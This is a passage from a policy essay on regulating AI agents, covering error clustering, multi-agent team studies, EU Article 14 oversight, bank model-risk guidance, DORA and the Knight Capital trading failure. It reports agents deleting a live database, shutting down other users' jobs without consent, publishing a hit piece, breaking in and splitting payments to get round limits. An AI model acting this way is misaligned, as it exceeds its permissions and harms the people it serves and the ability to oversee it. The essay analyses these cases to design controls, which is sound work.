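| All 500 steps harmful or none | 0.1% | 500 |

Real agents' errors seem to cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Postman, tested 19 models on linked tasks in simulated online services. If errors were independent, the models' success rate on single tasks would lead them to complete about 41% of twenty-task chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because the study judged each chain mainly on its last task and did not check every earlier one. The rest is probably because a model that can handle the early tasks in a given service tends to handle the later ones too.

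*The Horizon Gap (2026)*, a survey of research on long tasks, describes independent errors as "a useful null model" and suggests that runs tend to go either well or very badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict. According to the survey, risk could also grow during a run, because an agent on a long task has to compress its history to save space and may drop a safety instruction that hasn't been relevant so far.

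The 39% figure is therefore an illustration, and probably too high for an agent whose errors cluster. But clustering also makes errors harder to catch in testing. If harmful errors come in bursts of 50, a company that tests its agent on 50 full-length runs has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If errors were independent, it would almost certainly see a problem within the first ten runs.

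Errors can also be correlated across companies. Anthropic warned after the first shop trial that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. If a thousand landlords used the Denver agent and a popular accounting program changed its invoice layout, many might pay their roofers twice in the same week.

### When several agents share the work

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents, which makes it even harder to find the step where somebody should have intervened. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), a study by researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and elsewhere, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.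 Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and set-up about thirty times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. Capability did not predict the result on another task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

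The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often, and when they found that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and give every agent a written safety specification.

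There is reason for some caution about the size of these gaps. The goals conflicted by design, and a team that missed more cases also saved more money, so the score partly measures a shift in priorities. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to label the agents' behaviour. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained much less.

A decision-centred rule could apply to a hospital that used the finished software, because the hospital would be making decisions about patients. But the lapse occurred earlier, while eight agents were each writing one part of the program and none of them was deciding whether to treat anyone.

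In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each acted for a different user but had to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and normally ran each scenario twenty times. In every setting, teams of agents produced worse results for the group than one coordinating agent that served everybody.

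When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent instead, between four and seven times a run on average.

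In another setting, personal-assistant agents put together a shared food order or travel booking, and one user had made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of runs that agent had not read it before ordering. Of the runs that had previously failed with Opus 5, 73% succeeded when Paliskara and colleagues blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again.

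These fixes suggest that much of the problem comes from how people set agents up, which engineers can change. In a simulated clinic, better instructions allowed teams of agents to outperform the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues scored the main outcomes mechanically, but they used AI judges to label consent and fabricated claims, and did not check those labels against human judgement. They cite the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents as evidence that failures in groups of agents can do serious harm outside a laboratory.

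The clinic example also shows that a law about decisions is an awkward fit for groups of agents. Each patient had an agent, and urgent patients could get an appointment only if a routine one moved. Suppose an urgent patient gets no appointment because seventeen agents, each acting reasonably for its own user, failed to rearrange the calendar. This affects her access to health care, but it would be hard to say who owed her an explanation, because the clinic may have decided nothing and did not choose the other patients' agents.

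A group can do badly even when no agent makes a worse choice than before. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity (2026)*, nine agents chose between services with limited capacity, using random numbers the researchers gave them to help them choose. When all nine received the same number, they tended to crowd into the same service and leave capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number reduced the waste, although the overall rate at which agents chose each service hardly changed. An auditor who examined the agents one by one would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

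### Overseeing a stream of actions

Human review works for a rental application because the decision can be delayed until someone has reviewed it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and no later explanation or appeal would have restored the data.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing this kind of harm, because it covers how a system runs as well as what it decides. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

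Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these tools will work for agents. Somebody must specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult when a system operates in unfamiliar situations. Reversal needs a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an agent has sent money or published something. They also point out that Article 14 puts most of the burden on the provider. The deployer must assign competent people, follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but has no clear duty to build the more complex controls that the provider recommends.

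Wang and colleagues' study gives some support to both sides. They had Claude examine 95 failed runs by six systems of agents. Restoring the agent's state to the moment before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. But the error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, and in 72% of runs there was evidence against it before the failure. In most of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. A person or a separate monitoring system might have had time to act, although a sample of failed runs excludes those that were saved because somebody caught the error.

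Waiting for the agent to ask for help is unlikely to be enough. Wan and colleagues gave models tools for requesting clarification or reporting that they were stuck. On tasks that no model completed, the models used those tools in eight of 1,710 attempts and nearly always submitted a wrong answer instead.

Having a person check every step is not realistic either. At thirty seconds a step, a 500-step task would take more than four hours to review, and the reviewer would probably stop reading carefully well before the end. An automatic monitor that blocked 90% of harmful steps would cut the 39% risk in the earlier example to about 5%. But if it also flagged 1% of harmless steps, it would raise about five false alarms in every run. Only one alarm in twelve would be real, and staff used to dismissing false alarms would be likely to dismiss the real ones too.

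A sensible company would therefore focus its checks on the steps that nobody can undo. If five of the 500 steps are payments, deletions or publications, a person can approve those five in a few minutes. Financial regulators already require some automatic limits on trading software.

Article 14 is compatible with this approach. It requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", allows providers to build them into the system, and doesn't require a person to watch each step. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the article treats oversight mainly as human attention, when agents need technical controls such as anomaly detection and automatic logs. That seems a little harsh, since another part of the Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Their call for technical standards that deal with agents explicitly is more convincing, because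 a provider can't tell from Article 14 whether an agent may delete a database without asking.

The larger limitation is that Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of regulated products. The list does not include running a snack shop, repairing a company's software or contributing to a charting library, so Article 14 would not have required a stop button for any of the agents in those cases even if it had already been in force.

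### Small harms that add up

Some harm comes from many acts that are each too small to complain about. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh, who describes a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents that strains volunteers' ability to review them. If rejecting a poor submission takes ten minutes and a project receives thirty a week, a volunteer loses five hours a week and useful repairs wait longer. The delay leaves millions of people who depend on the software very slightly worse off, almost all without knowing why.

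An AI agent can ask twenty roofing firms for a quote almost as easily as three. If the agents of a thousand landlords in Denver each did so for one repair, and every quote took fifteen minutes, the city's roofers would spend 5,000 hours on quotes, nearly all of them for jobs they would not get. Each request would be polite, lawful and reasonable from the landlord's point of view. The roofers would presumably raise their prices to recover the cost.

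Srinivasan and colleagues' news recommender raises the same problem with information. One more false article among fifty recommendations does little harm to any one reader, and no reader could show that it changed what they believed or did. A notice and a right of appeal would do little for someone who doesn't know anything has happened.

The case for relying on existing law is weakest when small harms are spread across many people. A company whose software mistakenly pays a roofer eleven times has a loss, a record of it and a good reason to sue or to fix the software. A volunteer who has lost ten minutes has no claim worth bringing, even if thousands of volunteers together have lost a lot of time. Existing law can still help where a regulator or a platform acts for everyone affected, but someone has to keep count of these small losses.

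Matplotlib's maintainers tried to deal with the problem through a rule about actions, which requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand the changes. The rule applies before a volunteer spends time on a review, whether or not the code affects a decision about anyone. But it relies on people to follow it, and the agent that later attacked Shambaugh submitted its code anyway.

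## How bank model-risk guidance works and why it leaves out agents

American bank supervisors decided in 2026 to leave AI agents out of their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly on 17 April. The Federal Reserve numbers it SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

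The agencies said briefly that they left agents out because the technology is new and changing fast. A better reason becomes clear when one tries to check an agent the way banks check a credit model.

### What counts as a model, and how much it matters

SR 26-2 covers only complex quantitative methods that produce estimates, such as a formula for a borrower's chance of default. The agencies excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a branch's expenses. They also excluded rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as a program that blocks every card payment over $5,000. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes these exclusions as narrowing the earlier definition.

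A language model arguably fits the guidance's definition of a model, since it calculates the probability of each possible next word, but a bank that uses one to write letters relies on the words and never looks at the probabilities. The guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, so the question doesn't need to be settled.

The Federal Reserve distinguishes between a model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from factors such as complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier.

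A bank might use one formula to approve $9 billion of mortgages and a very similar one to choose which customers get a leaflet about savings accounts. Even if the mathematics were equally unreliable in both, the mortgage formula would need thorough validation, while the bank might only list the leaflet formula, monitor its performance and check that nobody had started using it for something more important. An accurate model can also be high-risk if it is misused, for example if a bank builds it on data about homeowners and then applies it to landlords.

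Exposure would probably be a poor measure for an agent because it reflects how heavily the bank relies on an output, while the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent that refunds $30 overdraft fees has a tiny portfolio, but it could do more damage than the size of the fees suggests if its login also lets it close accounts. The coding agent at PocketOS was supposed to be fixing a problem in a test environment when it deleted the live database.

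### A check on 10,000 loans

Validation under SR 26-2 has three components. Experts review the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model is getting worse as the bank's products, customers or markets change. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, and the reviewers need enough independence and standing to force a change.

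Outcomes analysis is the easiest of these to show with numbers. Suppose a model predicted that 400 out of 10,000 loans would default within a year, and 520 did. If each loan had a 4% chance of default and the loans were independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count would typically stray from 400 by luck, would be

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6

The actual count was 120 higher than expected, a gap of about 6.1 standard deviations. Luck alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 million such portfolios.

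This would be strong evidence against the model if loans defaulted independently, but a recession or a factory closure can push many borrowers into default together. If the correlation between any two defaults were just 0.01, the standard deviation would rise to about 197, and 120 extra defaults would be unremarkable. The bank therefore has to find out where the extra defaults occurred. If 100 of them were in one town where the main employer had shut, the model might be sound and the bank might have lent too much in that town. If they were spread evenly across the country and the economy had been steady, the model's predicted probabilities were probably too low. The bank could then recalibrate the model by multiplying every predicted probability by 1.3, add a safety margin to its output, or rebuild it.

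### The same check on a complaints agent

Suppose the bank hands 10,000 customer complaints to an agent that runs on a general-purpose model. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the account, refunds a fee or declines to, writes to the customer and closes the case.

The agent handles complaints without predicting that, say, 400 will go badly, so the bank has no quantitative estimate to test. The bank could set a target, such as having no more than 4% of customers write back about the same problem, and find that 520 did. The arithmetic would be the same, but the 4% would be a manager's target rather than the agent's prediction. Missing it might mean that the agent was bad or that the target was unrealistic. In either case, the agent contains no default rate that the bank could multiply by 1.3.

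An agent's purpose is also only partly defined. The Federal Reserve describes effective development as starting with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data and tests. The bank can write "handles complaints about fees", but the company that trained the underlying model had nothing so specific in mind, and customers won't keep to it. A customer might complain about a $30 charge and ask in the next sentence whether she should remortgage. Under SR 26-2, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider analysing the new use first, but an agent could extend its own use several times in a single morning.

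The outcome is the hardest thing to supply. A bank can count defaults, but a closed complaint may mean that the customer is satisfied or that she has given up. A customer who received a refund she wasn't owed is unlikely to report it. The bank would have to pay people to read and judge a sample of cases. If they read 400 and found that the agent had mishandled 12, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 5.2%.

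That would be worth knowing, but if the agent sent one customer's bank statements to another in one case out of every 10,000, a sample of 400 would have a 96% chance of missing it. And if the vendor updated the model the following month, the 3% would apply only to the previous version of the agent.

Conceptual soundness is harder still to assess. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may not give banks their code, data or methods, but still expects a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data. A bank can do this for a credit score with twenty inputs, but has little hope of doing it for a model that another company trained on a large part of the internet. In practice, checking the complaints agent would be more like supervising a new employee than back-testing a formula.

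### Footnote 3

The exclusion is in a footnote, under which the bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the document doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that such tools remain subject to the general expectations for banks, including those on operational risk.

Other kinds of AI are still covered, so the guidance can apply to only part of a product. If the complaints agent checks a conventional fraud score before it refunds a fee, the guidance covers the score but not the refund. An excluded tool can also affect a covered model. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article, describes auditors tracing data from generative tools through credit models and into a bank's reserves for loan losses. Poor input data adds to a model's inherent risk, so whoever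 validates the credit model should ask where the data came from.

The footnote would matter more if SR 26-2 were itself enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following the guidance, although supervisors can still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they have many complex models or unusual activities, but a $2 billion bank that rents a complaints agent from a vendor would be outside the main audience even without the footnote.

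Many smaller banks also have a state supervisor. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI.

### Gap or sensible restraint?

Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion soon after it appeared. *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* explained that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technology might need a different approach. Bowman argued that other risk-management and governance practices should support the adoption of agents.

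The complaints agent supports this argument. If supervisors had insisted on outcomes analysis, the bank would probably have produced something like the 4% target, which would have completed the file but taught everyone very little. Examiners have asked about AI despite the exclusion. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun to raise it in routine examinations. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

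The opinion article in American Banker goes further and calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for these systems. It warns that rigid validation rules might prevent a bank from using defensive tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, while attackers use similar tools without needing approval. The warning is less persuasive as a defence of the footnote, because SR 26-2 already lets banks use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The agencies could have applied the same exception to agents.

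Critics see the exclusion as a gap. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents by themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies.

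A separate change strengthens their case. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. Either policy might be reasonable alone, but together they let a bank decide for itself what controls its agents need, while an examiner who disagrees must meet a higher standard before formally criticising it.

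The agencies were probably right to exclude agents from validation as SR 26-2 describes it, but they didn't need to exclude them from the rest of the guidance. A bank can keep an inventory of its agents, name someone responsible for each one and have independent experts challenge how staff use them, without any quantitative estimates. SR 26-2 also recommends looking at aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data or methods and could fail together. This risk seems more pressing for agents than for credit models, since a bank could easily run thirty agents on one company's language model.

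In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and, in particular, on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

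On 4 November the OCC (2026), acting without the other two agencies, partly filled this gap by issuing a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. The OCC notes that the April guidance covers other AI and describes the new framework as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI".

The framework differs from SR 26-2 in what it treats as risky. A bank may classify a system by the potential consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much the bank lets the system do by itself. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 would leave out that agent even without footnote 3, because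 such rule-based software isn't a model.

An examiner might look for a document that sets out what the complaints agent may do, who can start it, which systems it can reach and when a person has to step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility and the scope of permissions among the factors a bank could consider.

With a document like that, the bank can test the agent without needing a prediction. If the agent may refund up to $50 and may never change a customer's address, the bank can search the logs for larger refunds and changed addresses, and it should find none. The search would cover all 10,000 cases instead of a sample. It would not show whether a permitted $40 refund was deserved, so the bank would still need people to read some of the letters.

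The framework is no more binding than the April guidance. As Morrison Foerster point out, it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It also guides only the OCC's examiners, so examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC might ask the banks they supervise quite different questions.

### Supervisors that included agents

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) kept the idea of model risk but widened the definition of a model. Its new *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks. The earlier version applied only to models producing quantitative estimates, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, whereas the new one applies to any model that "processes input data to generate results". Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) adds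 that neither the source nor the purpose of the model matters. When commenters complained that the definition was too broad, OSFI replied that it was "intentionally broad".

The complaints agent would almost certainly count as a model under Canada's E-23, but the bank would still have no outcome to compare. E-23 also seems to be written more for reports than for actions. It describes a model's result component as presenting outputs in a format that is useful to business lines and control functions (quoted in Deeth Williams Wall, 2026). That description fits a risk estimate sent to a manager better than a refund that has already reached the customer's account. A Canadian bank will have to work out whether the "result" to validate is the agent's letter, the refund or the whole series of steps.

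The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took a middle position in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which came into force in May 2024. It defines a model as a quantitative method, much as the American agencies do, but accepts qualitative outputs, so a written reply to a complaint could count. It also expects banks to consider applying relevant parts of the statement to important rule-based systems. The version issued in 2023 did not exclude generative or agentic AI. However, the statement covers only banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so a smaller bank without that permission could run a very capable agent and not be covered.

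Singapore wrote its guidance around AI instead of models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026, to take effect a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) explains that the November 2025 draft covered oversight, policies and procedures, controls throughout a system's life, and whether an institution had the skills to use AI. Fintech News Singapore reports that the MAS chairman, Gan Kim Yong, called the approach principles-based, so that institutions can apply it in proportion to the risk.

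In July 2026, MAS also published a white paper with banks and technology companies on safeguards for agents while they are running, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The white paper is an industry proposal and imposes no duties, but controls on a running agent could stop a bad refund before it goes out.

| Document | What it covers | Are agents included? | Effective from |
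|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (United States) | Complex methods that produce quantitative estimates | No | April 2026 |
| OCC framework for examiners (United States) | Use of AI by banks that the OCC supervises | Yes | November 2026 |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Any model that turns input data into results | Almost certainly | May 2027 |
| SS1/23 (United Kingdom) | Quantitative methods, including those with qualitative outputs | Probably | May 2024 |
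| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | All forms of AI | Yes | October 2027 |

Neither the Canadian nor the Singaporean document is in force yet, so it is too early to tell whether their broader definitions work better. There is some reason to expect the approaches to converge. An official from MAS led the drafting of a report on sound practices for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and Bowman (2026) presented the draft in July in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*. Bowman wants controls to depend on how an institution uses AI and whether that use is material, with lighter controls for low-risk uses. The controls on an agent would then depend heavily on how the bank measured materiality. The complaints agent would look harmless if the bank considered only the size of its refunds, but much of the risk comes from what else its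 login allows.

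## Sector rules that limit operations and actions directly

The American agencies left AI agents out of SR 26-2, but a bank that runs an agent is still subject to bank supervision. Its supervisor expects it to keep payments flowing, control who can move money and report serious failures, whether or not a decision about a customer came first. Defenders of existing law therefore have a strong argument that Colorado's statute doesn't deal with duplicate payments because they are a matter for other rules. To show that agents escape the law, a critic also has to examine the rules on operations and actions.

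Finance is the best place to test this reply because its rules on automated systems are older and more detailed than those of most industries. One of these rules was already in force when a 45-minute software failure cost an American brokerage over $460 million.

### How operational-risk rules work

Operational-risk management starts with a record of what has gone wrong. Under the Basel Committee's standards, a bank sorts its operational losses into seven event types. If a bank's AI agent paid the same invoice eleven times, the loss would go under "execution, delivery and process management", while a payment to a fraudster's account would go under "external fraud".

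Past losses can also raise the amount of capital a bank must hold. In the Basel formula, the charge for operational risk is

BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

BIC, the business indicator component, grows with the bank's income and activity. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. For a bank with a BIC of €270 million and average losses of €18 million, LC is also €270 million, so the logarithm equals one. If agents' mistakes pushed average losses up to €20 million, the charge would rise by about €8.6 million, giving the bank a reason to fix its agents even if no customer complained. But the EU and the UK chose to set the multiplier at one, which removes this incentive.

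Internal controls are meant to prevent losses. For example, one employee enters a supplier's new bank details and another approves them, so a forged email has to fool two people. An agent can weaken this control without breaking any instruction if one login lets it both change the details and release the payment, because the bank has then combined two jobs it used to keep separate.

The EU's main law on technology failures in finance is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. Under DORA, banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies must be able to "withstand, respond to and recover from" any disruption involving their technology, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

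DORA requires an EU bank to identify the systems that support its important functions, test them at least once a year and be able to restore data on systems separate from the originals. These duties apply well before anything goes wrong, such as an agent deleting half the records in a customer database it was meant to tidy. PocketOS, whose backups were on the same volume as its live database, would probably have failed a restoration requirement like this.

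After the deletion, the bank must judge the incident's severity by criteria such as the number of customers affected, the length of the outage and the cost. If it judges the incident major, it must notify its supervisor within four hours of that decision, and no later than a day after noticing the problem. It must send a fuller report within another three days and a final one, with the root cause, about a month after that.

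DORA fits the deletion better than a wrong payment. It defines an incident as an event, or "a series of linked events", that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A bank can therefore treat a long run of small steps as one incident. But an agent that uses a valid login to pay a genuine supplier eleven times has arguably not compromised the security of the bank's systems. DORA's wider definition of payment-service incidents would probably cover similar errors in customers' payments, but if the bank only overpaid its own roofer, it would have to rely on its general operational-risk controls.

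Suppliers matter because banks rent much of their technology. The first annual report under DORA traced about a third of technology failures to outside companies, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). DORA's Article 28 makes a financial firm "fully responsible" for compliance even when it uses an outside service, so the Dublin bank can't pass its duties to the agent's developer. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts. For important functions, it also needs the right to audit the supplier and a workable plan for leaving.

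### Limits before an order goes out

Rules on automated trading come closest to regulating software one action at a time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when customers send their own orders through the broker's systems. The broker must have controls that block an order if it would take the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another order. The price and size checks must cover orders sent over a short period as well as single orders. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

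The EU's equivalent, a 2017 European Commission regulation usually called RTS 6, is more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must use price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price. It must also cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages its systems send to an exchange. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must shut down until a designated employee restarts it. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that caused them. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders as a last resort.

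All these checks depend on whether the next order fits within the limits, not on who or what chose it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The American rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

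Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused the software switch that had once activated Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with that switch on worked correctly on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth.

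Power Peg originally stopped once it had filled a parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not retest the code. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned them of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg there too. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had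 sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

Most of Knight's individual trades probably looked ordinary. They averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have done little. The damage came from making roughly 1,500 trades a second, which a limit on the running total would have caught. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not linked that limit to the system that sent orders. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Stopping there would have cost Knight about $140,000, assuming losses also grew steadily.

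No language model was involved, and nobody at Knight chose to make those 4 million trades. Few cases show more clearly how a sequence of actions can cause harm without any consequential decision. The SEC did not need to identify a decision to bring its case, because it could point to missing controls. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, tie a firm-wide capital limit to order entry, or tell its staff when to disconnect a faulty system. The rule has no separate clause on kill switches, but *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists controls to halt a malfunctioning system among the lessons for other brokers.

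The case also shows that a good rule achieves little if a firm misunderstands it. Knight had assessed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by using test data in the live market, Knight made only narrow fixes to that system. Its chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

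Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the failure had cost, so the loss was probably the stronger deterrent.

### What carries over to other agents

The Denver property company could copy much of this. Suppose the roofing invoice is for $4,800. A $5,000 limit on single payments would stop none of the eleven payments, just as a limit on order size would have done little at Knight. A limit of $10,000 a month per contractor would stop every payment after the second and cut the loss from $48,000 to $4,800. If the payment system accepted each invoice number only once, the company would lose nothing.

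| Control on trading | Version for the Denver agent | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | A person approves any payment over $5,000 | Well |
| Block on duplicate orders | One payment per invoice number | Well, if contractors number their invoices |
| Shutdown after repeated runs | The agent stops after three payments to one contractor in a week | Fairly well |
| Price collar | A person checks any bill 30% above the usual price | Only for work that has a usual price |
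| Cancelling unexecuted orders | The company revokes the agent's logins | Partly, because sent emails and settled payments remain |

The controls work less well for actions that don't resemble a share order. An order specifies a stock, whether to buy or sell, a quantity and perhaps a price, and software can check all of these almost instantly. Limits on numbers like these wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a tenant to promise her a new kitchen, or from sending her medical letter to the plumber. The company could limit how many emails the agent sends in an hour, but even the first email could be harmful.

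A general agent may also find another way to do what a limit prevents, which Knight's router could not. Given a $7,000 bill and a $5,000 payment limit, it might split the payment in two because people often pay large bills in parts. The company therefore needs to limit the total effect of the agent's actions as well as the use of each tool, but that total is hard to define when one of the tools is a web browser.

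In trading, a licensed broker with duties to the SEC also has to check each order before it reaches the exchange, no matter who wrote the software. Payments are similar, since most pass through a bank or payment company. Most other actions have no licensed intermediary. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, was well placed to ask for confirmation before erasing it, but had no duty comparable to a broker's under Rule 15c3-5.

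When nobody checks an action in advance, general law can still apply afterwards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Denver tenant who was promised a new kitchen by email might try a similar argument.

### Applying existing duties to agents

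British regulators have begun to explain how existing law applies to AI agents, without waiting for a new statute. On 30 October 2026 the competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It covers personal AI agents, which act for individual users, and sets out how the four regulators will work together.

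The regulators followed this with a letter to ministers on 16 November. According to the DRCF (2026), they also used the letter to set out what they expect of companies bringing such agents to market. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators would presumably have less reason to complain if they could require a meeting before every launch.

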